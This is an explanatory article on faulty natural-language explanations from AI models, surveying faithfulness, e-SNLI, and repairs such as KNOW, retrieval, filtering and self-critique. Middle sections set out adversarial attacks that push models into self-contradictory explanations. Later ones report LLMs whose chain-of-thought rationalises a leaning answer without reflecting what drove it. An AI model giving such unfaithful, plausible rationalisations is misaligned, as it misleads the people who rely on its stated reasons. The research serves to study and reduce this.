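# Incorrect natural-language explanations of AI decisions: how errors are reduced, how explanations are scored automatically, and what the scores say about human results

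## What a natural-language explanation is and how it can be wrong

A natural-language explanation is one or more sentences that a computer system gives as the reason for a model's output. Developers add them to image classifiers, chest X-ray readers, fact-checking tools and chatbots, mostly because people can understand them without technical training. But a fluent explanation can be false, even when the output is right.

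*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies how people identify birds with the help of AI labels and explanations. In one example, the program labels a photograph "Cerulean Warbler" and explains that the bird has a grey head, which Cerulean Warblers do not have. If the label is correct, someone who knows warblers might still distrust it because the explanation looks wrong, while someone who doesn't might accept the label and come to believe something false about the species.

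The explained model is the model whose output the explanation is about, here the classifier. The explainer is the system that writes the explanation, which can be the explained model itself or a different system.

### Who writes the explanation

When a user asks a large language model (LLM) why it gave an answer, its reply is a self-explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts explaining systems by the order in which they produce the answer y and the explanation z for an input x. A predict-then-explain system produces y from x, then z from x and y. An explain-then-predict system produces z from x, then y from x and z. A self-rationalising system learns to produce both together. The order matters because an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. An explanation written first could have, but Sun notes that even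 a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering, may rationalise an answer without reflecting what influenced it.

Developers can also train a model on explanations that people wrote. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected more than half a million of these for a language task and trained networks to output a label with an explanation in the same style. This training rewards resemblance to the human explanation, without comparing the output to the computation behind the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that such a text generator will mainly produce sentences that convince people, with no guarantee that they reflect the model.

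Or the explainer can be a separate component, as in the warbler case. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, designed the method that Morrison and colleagues used. The explainer receives features of the photograph and the species that the classifier predicted, and writes a sentence word by word. Training minimises

L − λ · E[R(s)], where R(s) = p(C | s).

The relevance loss L falls as the explainer gives more probability to the words that people used when they described the picture. The reward R(s) is the probability that another network, which receives only the generated sentence s, assigns to the right species C. E is the average over sentences that the explainer might generate, and λ sets how much the reward counts. So training favours sentences that sound like descriptions of the picture and that set one species apart from others. (The arrangements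 overlap: this explainer learned from human sentences too, although nobody had asked the people who wrote them to explain a classification.)

Neither term checks each body part against the photograph. As a result, according to *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the explainer may learn to mention a feature that is common in a species without regard to the image. That would explain why it mentions a red beak when most birds of the species have one but the bird in the photo doesn't, though it doesn't obviously explain why it mentions a grey head when the species never has one.

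A post-hoc explanation is produced after the output, for a model that was not built to be interpretable. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) list as an advantage that post-hoc methods cannot harm the model's performance, because its training is already over. They also compare sentences with feature attributions, which list or rank the input features that most influenced an output. Feature attributions stay close to the input and can be hard to interpret. Sentences can use abstract concepts and are easier to understand, but they may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

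How much that drawback matters depends on what the explainer is for. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how the model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains why the output fits the evidence ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification, which they considered more useful to people who know little about computer vision. Readers can easily mistake a justification for an introspection because both use the word "because".

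### Four faults

"Incorrect" covers several different faults, and a repair for one can leave the others in place.

- A factual error is a false statement about the world or the input: a Cerulean Warbler with a grey head.
- An inconsistency is a contradiction between two explanations by the same model, for inputs that share a context: "Because there is a dog in the image" and, for a different question about the same picture, "Because there is no dog in the image".
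- A reason can fail to support the output: "The car accelerates because there is a red light."
- A reason can be true without having determined the output: a classifier files a message under "atheism" because of a word in its header, and the explanation cites the writer's arguments against God.

The sentences about the dog and the red light come from *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019). The header example is based on a real classifier, which Camburu and colleagues recount in *e-SNLI*. It separated Christian from atheist texts by header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", but the explanation given for it here is invented.

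An explanation is factually correct if what it says about the world or the input is true. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the output of the model being explained. An explanation can be factually correct but unfaithful, as in the header case, where the message does contain arguments against God but the classifier did not use them.

An explanation can also be false but faithful, as the dog case can show. Suppose the picture does contain a dog, which the model detects when asked "Is there an animal in the image?" but misses when asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?" Its second explanation, that there is no dog, is false, but it is faithful because missing the dog is why the model answered "No". Camburu and colleagues conclude that an inconsistency exposes an unfaithful explanation, a faulty decision process, or both, and that finding out which requires further investigation.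 Someone who checked only whether each explanation was true would reject the one about the dog and accept the one about the atheist's arguments.

Even factual correctness depends on what an explanation is checked against. Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it matched a bird guide's description of the species that the classifier had predicted. A participant quoted in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study with users of a bird-identification app, compared the explanation with the photograph instead, and would not believe an output whose explanation mentioned red feathers when the photo showed none. The two checks can give different results, because an explanation that mentions a male's colours may match the guide's description of the species but not a photograph of a female.

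### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure it separately from faithfulness. In their courtroom example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason that the judge assumes is the model's own. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

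They also argue that people should not score faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could tell how the model had decided would not need the explanation. The objection seems to apply equally to an LLM judge (a large language model used to rate explanations), at least when the judge is given only the text.

Better human decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task. The highlights help because their appearance depends on whether the output is right, but they reveal nothing about how the model decided. This complicates any attempt to connect automatic scores with human results,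 because a good result on one may not come from the property the other measures.

Sun points out that we can't directly observe what determined a model's output, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. A common test uses a counterfactual input, which is an edited version of the original input, to see whether the output changes. If inserting a word flips the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests on some inputs, because any explanation simplifies. They recommend assessing how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

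Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the explained model's outputs. In the human version, which researchers call forward simulation, a person receives the input and the explanation, has no access to the model, and guesses what it produced. A second model can take the person's place. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, describe a score of this kind for human-written explanations, where the target is the task's correct answer:

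simulatability score = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The normalized simulatability gain, a more recent metric, is also based on how much explanations improve an observer's predictions. On all metrics of this kind, an explanation can score well just by revealing the label. For example, "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" lets anyone predict the label, whether or not the red eyes affected the decision.

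### The e-SNLI dataset

Many experiments on explanations use the e-SNLI dataset. It extends SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. Camburu and colleagues added human explanations of the labels. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", the label is entailment and the explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". In a neutral pair, the premise mentions a child and a woman and the hypothesis mentions a mother and daughter. The explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother".

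The explanations came from 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received the premise, the hypothesis and the label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. The training set has 549,367 pairs with one explanation each. The validation set (9,842 pairs) and the test set (9,824 pairs) have three explanations per pair.

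Camburu and colleagues searched the collection for empty formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. They also graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those with only some of the required arguments. The error rate was 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several arguments or repeated the hypothesis. A model that imitated these explanations perfectly would therefore still get about one in ten wrong. Yao and colleagues reject treating human explanations as a gold standard, because two people can correctly explain the same label in quite different words.

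Two other features of e-SNLI affect what an experiment on it can show. First, single words in the hypothesis can reveal the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" appears mostly in entailments. A model can choose the label from such words and still output a sensible sentence about the premise. That sentence would then not give the real reason for the label, as in the atheism case. Second, an explanation usually shows which label it supports, but not always. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

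### The person who reads the explanation

An AI system's advice and its explanation can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The table shows these for an imagined photograph of a Magnolia Warbler, with the explanations checked against a bird guide, as in Morrison and colleagues' study.

| Advice | Explanation | Label on the screen | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
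| Right | Right | Magnolia Warbler | Yellow belly, black stripes on the breast, grey head |
| Right | Wrong | Magnolia Warbler | White belly |
| Wrong | Right | Yellow-billed Cuckoo | Brown, with a white belly |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yellow-billed Cuckoo | Black wing |

An AI can give wrong advice with a correct explanation. If it mislabels a bird as a cuckoo, the explanation counts as correct if it fits a cuckoo, even though it does not fit the bird in the picture. An attentive user could notice the mismatch and catch the wrong label. A correct explanation can therefore help by supporting good advice or by exposing bad advice.

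Team accuracy is the most obvious human result to measure. It is the share of final decisions that a person gets right after seeing the AI's advice. When it is higher than both the person's accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy alone, researchers call this complementary team performance.

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Morrison and colleagues have people decide before and after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, among those where they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, among cases where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Someone who follows all the advice gets a perfect score on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and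 the team accuracy equals the AI's.

Neither measure tests what people learn. Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* wanted explanations partly to get better at identifying birds themselves. If the label is right and the user accepts it, the decision counts as a success on every score above, even when the user now wrongly believes that Cerulean Warblers have grey heads. To detect that harm, a researcher has to test the person without the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) lists only three studies that deliberately varied whether explanations were correct, and describes one of them, on architectural styles, as also testing what participants could do unaided afterwards.

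## Contradictory explanations and repair with background knowledge

Detecting a contradiction takes less outside knowledge than detecting the other faults, because a checker only has to compare two of the model's own sentences. To detect a factual error, the checker has to know the truth, and to detect an unfaithful explanation, the checker has to know something about how the model decided.

Pairs of contradictory explanations are hard to find by hand. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues studied a network trained on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human explanations. They read the network's explanations for the first 50 test pairs, a sample of 20 that mentioned women, and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found no contradictions. An automatic search of the same test set found hundreds, including one about snowboarding.

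### The first attack

The search is an adversarial attack, which means that it looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. It keeps the premise fixed and changes only the hypothesis, so that both explanations are about the same situation. It has five steps:

1. Train a second network, the reverse explainer, to work backwards. It receives a premise and an explanation, and outputs a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
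2. Take an explanation that the original model has produced and write a list of statements that contradict it.
3. Give each statement to the reverse explainer, along with the premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis.
5. Check whether the model's new explanation matches a statement on the list, word for word.

For step 2, Camburu and colleagues deleted every "not". They also relied on people's tendency to explain each label with the same few sentence patterns, such as "X is a type of Y" for entailment, "not every X is Y" for neutral and "X is not Y" for contradiction. If the model explains an entailment with "Dog is a type of animal", the program puts "dog" and "animal" into the patterns for the other two labels and gets sentences such as "dog is not animal". The bad grammar did little harm, because the reverse explainer was trained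 on human-written hypotheses and usually still produced a normal sentence.

In the snowboarding case, the premise is "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. The reverse explainer then produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside". For that hypothesis, the model predicted contradiction and generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

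Across the test set, the attack found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. One unrealistic hypothesis was "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training". Applying the 82% rate to all 540 distinct pairs gives about 443 contradictions, or 4.51% of the size of the test set.

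Camburu and colleagues did not test whether the decisions or only the explanations were at fault. But this model generated its explanation first, and another network predicted the label from the explanation alone. A false explanation therefore usually led to a wrong label, so the decisions were probably at least partly at fault.

### The faster attack

*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) keeps this procedure but changes how the contradicting statements are written. Sentence patterns must be found by hand for every dataset, and they miss many ways to contradict a sentence, so the paper replaces them with three rules. Two of the rules use ConceptNet, a public database that stores commonsense facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle).

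- **Negation:** remove "not" from a sentence that has it, or add it to a simple sentence such as "A is B".
- **Antonyms:** replace one adjective or adverb with its opposite in ConceptNet, so that someone who is good at sports "is considered untalented".
- **Unrelated nouns:** if the sentence ends in a noun, replace it with one that ConceptNet lists as an opposite or as something distinct, such as "plant" for "human".

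The database contains mistakes, such as listing "man" as an antonym of "person", which would make "A biker is a man" contradict "A biker is a person". Jang and colleagues checked 3,000 detected contradictions by hand and excluded the bad entries they found.

In one of their examples, the premise is "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert". For the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." The negation rule turns this explanation into "A dirt bike is not a motorbike", and the reverse explainer produced the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike". This hypothesis means almost the same as the original, but the model predicted contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

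Jang and colleagues scored the attacks in two ways:

success rate = test instances with at least one detected contradiction ÷ all test instances

hit rate = detected contradictions ÷ contradicting statements tried

The success rate measures how much of the test set is affected, while the hit rate measures how efficient the search is. An attack that tries millions of useless statements can have a fair success rate but a very low hit rate.

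Both attacks were tested on WT5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters that outputs a label together with an explanation. On e-SNLI, the original attack took 10 days and tried about 24 million statements. It found 384 contradictions and had a success rate of 2.19%. The faster attack took 40 minutes and tried about 88,000 statements. It found 1,494 contradictions and had a success rate of 12.88%. These figures are adjusted for the share of new hypotheses that sounded natural, about four in five. The faster attack saves mainly by trying fewer statements, roughly nine per test pair instead of more than two thousand.

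Both runs used the same model, so a success rate depends on the attack as well as on the model. The original attack made WT5-base look nearly six times as consistent as the faster attack did. Even 12.88% is a lower limit, because the attack can find only contradictions that its three rules cover and that the model then repeats word for word.

### The KNOW repair

The contradictory explanations often went against common sense. One of them was "A water buffalo is a plant". Jang and colleagues therefore tried giving the models some common sense along with the input, using a method called KNOW:

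1. Extract the entities, such as "dirt bike" and "desert", from the part of the input that the attack keeps fixed.
2. Find all the ConceptNet triplets that contain each entity.
3. Score the triplets and keep the best one for each entity.
4. Turn these triplets into ordinary phrases and append them to the input.

The score of a triplet is

s = w × N / N_r.

Here w is a weight ConceptNet gives the triplet, and N_r is the number of retrieved triplets with the same relation. N is the sum of the N_r values over all of that entity's triplets. N is the same for each of these triplets, so their ranking depends only on w / N_r.

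Suppose a search for "dog" returns three RelatedTo triplets, each with a weight of 2, and one IsA triplet with a weight of 1. Then N = 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. Each RelatedTo triplet scores 2 × 10 / 3 ≈ 6.7, and the IsA triplet scores 1 × 10 / 1 = 10. KNOW keeps the IsA triplet, although its weight is half as large, because its relation is rarer.

This seems sensible if the common relations are vague, but a rare relation may not be relevant. In the dirt-bike example, KNOW added that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, which the model needed. It also added that air has oxygen, and a triplet connecting "desert" with "leave", which applies only to "desert" as a verb. With these additions, the model predicted entailment for both hypotheses and gave the same explanation for each.

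Jang and colleagues tested KNOW on WT5-base, on NILE, which does natural language inference, and on CAGE, which answers commonsense questions. The questions come from Cos-E, a dataset that gives each question three possible answers and a human explanation of the right one. On Cos-E, the attack changes only the two wrong answers.

| Model | Dataset | Success rate before KNOW | Success rate after KNOW | Marked as statistically significant |
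|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | Yes |
| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | No |
| CAGE | Cos-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | Yes |
| WT5-base | Cos-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | Yes |

Every success rate fell, and the models' accuracy rose slightly. CAGE has the largest relative improvement, but it is based on very few questions. The attack found only 13 contradictions for WT5-base on Cos-E, a success rate of 0.95%, so CAGE's rate fell from at most five questions (0.42%) to one (0.11%). WT5-base's improvement on Cos-E is also only one question, which makes its significance mark hard to understand, since its drop on e-SNLI is about 140 sentence pairs and has no mark. The e-SNLI results are better evidence, and they show a modest effect. KNOW removed slightly less than a quarter of NILE's successful attacks and about a ninth of WT5-base's.

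Jang and colleagues also report that the attack failed against the KNOW models on 58% of the examples where it had succeeded before. This figure leaves out the contradictions that KNOW introduced, which made up about 20% of the KNOW models' inconsistent examples.

The success rate is a share of the whole test set, the 58% is a share of the examples that were inconsistent before the repair, and the 20% is a share of those that were inconsistent after it. These figures don't convert neatly into one another. If 42 of 100 inconsistent examples were still inconsistent after the repair and made up 80% of the new total, that total would be about 53, a drop of nearly half. Neither model on e-SNLI improved that much. The 58% and 20% may be averages over models with very different numbers of contradictions, or may count contradictions rather than test instances.

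Some of the new contradictions seem to come from the added facts. For a premise about a collie on a sandy area, KNOW added that sand is related to rock. WT5-base then explained one hypothesis with "A sandy area is made of sand" and another with "A sandy area is made of stone". In other cases, a loosely related fact seemed to help. NILE had produced both "A dog is not a bird" and "A dog is a bird", but stopped producing the second after KNOW added that a dog is distinct from a cat. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals too. That is possible, but a comparison with randomly chosen facts would better test whether the fact's content mattered.

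### What a lower success rate leaves open

An example counts as defended if the attack finds no contradiction for it. Since the attack looks for exact matches, a model that starts contradicting itself in different words will seem to have improved. Jang and colleagues ruled out the simpler problem that the attack and the repair might draw on the same ConceptNet facts. Only 0.3% of the triplets overlapped on e-SNLI, and none did on Cos-E.

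A model's explanations could be unfaithful even if they never contradict each other. For example, the model could choose labels based on giveaway words such as "sleeping" but never mention those words in its explanations. KNOW doesn't fix this because it adds facts about things like dogs and deserts, not about how the model makes decisions.

Consistency also differs from how good an explanation seems to readers. On Cos-E, people rated WT5-base's explanations higher than CAGE's (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the attack succeeded more often on WT5-base. Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations are not necessarily more consistent. On e-SNLI, however, NILE had both the higher rating (0.80 against 0.76) and far fewer contradictions. These two comparisons, one of them based on a handful of questions, show little more than that a high rating does not guarantee consistency.

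### Retrieval as a repair

Retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up facts and adds them to the input, is now a standard technique for LLMs. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends it for errors caused by wrong or incomplete knowledge in the model. The survey also covers ways to make the search more precise, such as rewriting an unclear question first. One system, SlimPLM, has a model draft an answer before searching and uses the draft to work out which facts are missing. KNOW has no similar step. It looks up each entity by name and prefers rare relations, which is why it retrieved the fact about oxygen.

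Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, applied the same idea to questions about pictures. They replaced words in the questions with near-synonyms and found that the explanations could change completely. For a photo of people in costume, the answer to "Is this at an event?" is "yes". When they changed "event" to "invitational", the model answered "no" and explained that there were no people in the picture. To repair such errors, they had GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, write a sentence of background knowledge and appended it to the question. Given a sentence stating that events are organized gatherings of people, the model answered "yes" and explained that "there are people dressed up".

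Their results are weaker evidence for the repair than this example suggests, because they measured explanations mostly by similarity to human ones, did not count contradictions, and used a small model, DistilGPT2. Also, in their examples, GPT-4o's sentence is about the word in the original question ("event" or "dress"), not the word that replaced it ("invitational" or "gown"). A deployed system would have only the changed question, so it might not get such a helpful sentence. Even with the original question, the knowledge can be irrelevant. When asked for background on "the dress", GPT-4o described the photograph of a dress that went viral in 2015 because people disagreed about its colours.

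Retrieved text can also contain errors. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) argues that a model should rely on its own knowledge when that knowledge is correct and the retrieved text is wrong. This is difficult for a model that needed the retrieved facts because its own knowledge was unreliable.

All of these methods supply facts about the world, which can make an explanation more accurate without making it more faithful. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, instead retrieve facts about the model being explained. In their example, an image classifier labels a street scene "parking lot" with a probability of 52%. Their program removes one kind of object at a time and records how the probability changes. It falls to 17% without the cars and rises to 76% without the driveways. The program saves these numbers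 in a table, along with the main alternative label ("industrial area", at 11%), and an LLM uses the table to answer questions about the classifier's choice.

If this LLM writes that the cars were the main reason for the label, it bases that claim on a measurement, which KNOW does not provide. The explanation could still be wrong if the LLM misreads the table, or if removing objects one at a time misses their combined effect. But the errors would at least be traceable, because anyone can compare the explanation with the numbers.

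### Contradictions in large language models

Jang and colleagues attacked models that are tiny by current standards, and their success rates are weak evidence about today's LLMs. Later researchers have also moved away from exact matches. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, ask the model follow-up questions. If a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. Their consistency score is the share of follow-up answers that match such expectations, with an LLM in place of the reader.

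They then trained LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, on sets of mutually consistent answers and explanations written by other LLMs. Its consistency score rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the datasets used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Consistent explanations can still be false. In their own example, the consistent answer to the penguin question is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". Inconsistent explanations accompanied wrong answers slightly more often, but the correlation between consistency and accuracy was only about 0.1 before training and 0.19 after.

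*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) reports contradictions that arose without any adversarial attack. The researchers asked 15 LLMs pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, where exactly one answer should be "yes". Each model reasoned step by step before answering.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually got one such pair wrong. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly answered "no", giving the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked the reverse, it answered "no" again in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example that Arcuschin and colleagues show, its explanation for this second "no" was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation might seem reasonable to someone who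 read only that one. In other cases, the facts in a model's explanations changed to fit the answer. For example, the same film was given different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, so occasional slips don't count. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason at length before answering.

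GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% and WT5-base's 12.88% are hardly comparable because the two studies measured different things. For the WT5-base figure, Jang and colleagues searched for any single contradiction, using inputs designed to produce one. For the GPT-4o-mini figure, Arcuschin and colleagues asked plain questions and required a pattern over 20 responses. In the newer study, models that reason at length did much better, but progress was uneven. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher rate (1.84%) than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.45%). These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for their successors.

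Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models contradict themselves because the wording of a question often makes them lean towards "yes" or "no", and they then build an argument for that answer. In support, the researchers could partly predict the leaning from a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. But they accept that the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning could accurately reflect faulty recall. Camburu and colleagues described the same ambiguity for the dog in the picture. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, so the 0.04% is not an estimate of how often Claude's reasoning is unfaithful.

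Pairs of opposite questions only work for comparisons. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more general test that derives yes-or-no questions from whatever the explanation claims. If a model explains that someone was giving because they donated items to an auction, the program might ask whether donating items implies giving, and expect a "yes". Writing good questions was difficult. Human raters judged 45% of the best version's questions fully usable, compared with 38.3% of those an LLM wrote without the program's help. The evaluation covered only 20 explanations from one model and didn't measure how often the model contradicted itself.

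A test can also indicate an inconsistency where there is none. Researchers sometimes edit a step in a model's reasoning and treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was not using that reasoning. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) examined such edits in existing datasets and judged more than half too weak to justify a different answer. In one example, the original reasoning is that snow is cold and slippery, and that wearing sandals in the snow can make your feet cold and wet. The edited version includes "Snow is warm" but still ends with cold, wet feet. A model that keeps its answer may well be following the edited reasoning.

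## Filtering and rewriting explanations after they are generated

Filtering and rewriting are applied after a model has generated an explanation, whereas KNOW and other retrieval methods change what the model reads beforehand. A filter keeps or discards the explanation, while a rewriting method has a model produce a better version. Neither requires new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so developers can use them even with models they cannot retrain.

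### Rejecting answers that come with false explanations

One early idea was to treat a false explanation as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four LLMs with few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains some solved examples. These examples included explanations, so the models explained their own answers too.

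In one dataset of artificial puzzles, the model reads statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and must answer who hangs out with a student. A correct explanation repeats the two relevant statements, so a program can check it by looking for exact matches. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, answered before explaining, 95.2% of its explanations supported the answer but only 51.6% were true.

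True explanations mostly came with correct answers. Overall, 54.8% of the answers were correct, and in 89.6% of cases the answer was correct and the explanation true, or the answer was wrong and the explanation false. The answer must therefore have been right about 93% of the time when the explanation was true and about 14% of the time when it was false. So even an explanation written after the answer can be good evidence of whether the answer is correct.

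Ye and Durrett used this to filter InstructGPT's answers. Their program goes through the five most probable answers and picks the first one with a true explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The program discards false explanations along with their answers rather than correcting them.

For harder questions about encyclopedia passages, the researchers judged the explanations by hand. By the same arithmetic, about 6% of answers with a false explanation were correct, compared with 76% of those with a true one. A false explanation therefore almost always meant a wrong answer, but about one in four answers with a true explanation were also wrong.

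Exact matching doesn't work on ordinary text, so Ye and Durrett estimated truth from shared words. A sentence's score is the share of its words that also occur in the best-matching passage, and an explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. In one example, InstructGPT explained that the manga "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters, a number from a decoy passage about another title. The number in the right passage is 24. Counting whole words, "Seito Shokun! has 64 chapters" shares three of its five words with the right passage and scores 0.6. The correct number would add only one matching word, raising the score to 0.8.

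The score v then goes into a calibrator, a small model that adjusts the LLM's confidence in each answer:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

Here p holds the LLM's original probabilities, W and b are weights learned from extra labeled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. On e-SNLI, with 128 labeled examples, the calibrator raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator without v reached 65.4%, so the explanations contributed about three of the nine points gained.

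Even those three points may have little to do with whether the explanations are true. In this formula, v makes particular labels more or less likely, regardless of which label the LLM preferred. The calibrator could have learned, for example, that explanations with little overlap tend to go with neutral pairs.

### Choosing the explanation that people accept

A filter can also select from several explanations of the same answer. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 questions with the correct answers and had it write five explanations for each answer. It generated one by always taking the most probable next word and the other four by random sampling. Three crowdworkers then judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

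The researchers trained a smaller language model, T0-3B, to predict these judgements and pick the best of the five explanations. They counted a pick as a success only if all three workers had accepted it.

| How the explanation was picked | Commonsense questions | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| By the trained filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
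| Best possible pick | 82.0% | 52.4% |

For almost half of the SNLI pairs, none of the five explanations satisfied all three workers, and no filter could have helped.

This filter selects for acceptability, which is close to plausibility. When it replaced GPT-3's most probable explanation, people rated the replacement more informative and more supportive of the answer, but less grammatical and, for the commonsense questions, less factual. For an SNLI pair in which an officer stands to the left of a large structure, the filter chose an explanation that begins "An officer in a structure standing to one side". All three workers had accepted this explanation, although it wrongly places the officer in the structure.

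The filter also does not select for faithfulness. GPT-3 did not choose the answers it explained in this study, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it could explain answers it would not have chosen as well as those it would have. They advised against using its explanations in real applications until researchers understood why.

### The critique-and-revision loop

If none of the available explanations is good, a filter has nothing to offer. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, have the model rewrite its explanation instead. The same model does every step:

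1. It receives the input x and gives an answer y.
2. It receives x and y and writes a first explanation, ideally of no more than two short sentences.
3. It receives feedback on the explanation.
4. It receives x, y, the current explanation and the feedback, and writes a revised explanation.

Steps 3 and 4 can repeat, and Wang and Atanasova ran up to three rounds. The answer doesn't change after step 1, so if it is wrong, the loop only polishes the explanation for it.

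They compared four kinds of feedback. The first is a written critique. The prompt asks the model whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning, what is missing or incorrect, and what to change. The other three are lists of the five input words that mattered most for the answer, which the model must work into its explanation:

- In the prompted version, the model itself gives every input word a score from 1 to 100.
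- In the attention version, a program reads the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each piece of text draws on earlier pieces.
- In the version with integrated gradients, a program moves from a neutral input to the real one in 500 or 1,000 small steps and adds up how strongly each word affects the answer.

The last two are feature attributions, which researchers normally show to people. Here they go back into the model as instructions for its next explanation. The program makes the list only once, but the written critique is new in every round.

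Wang and Atanasova scored the explanations with counterfactual inputs. GPT-4o made 20 versions of each input by inserting a random adjective or adverb, and an explanation counted as unfaithful if it did not mention an inserted word that had changed the answer.

### An invented example

Take the premise "A woman is sitting in a park" and the hypothesis "A woman is resting outdoors". Suppose that the model predicts entailment. After GPT-4o changes the hypothesis to "A woman is secretly resting outdoors", the model predicts neutral, with this explanation:

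"Someone who is sitting in a park is not necessarily resting."

This explanation fails the test because it leaves out "secretly". It also seems to misdescribe the decision, since the model did not reject "resting" before "secretly" was inserted.

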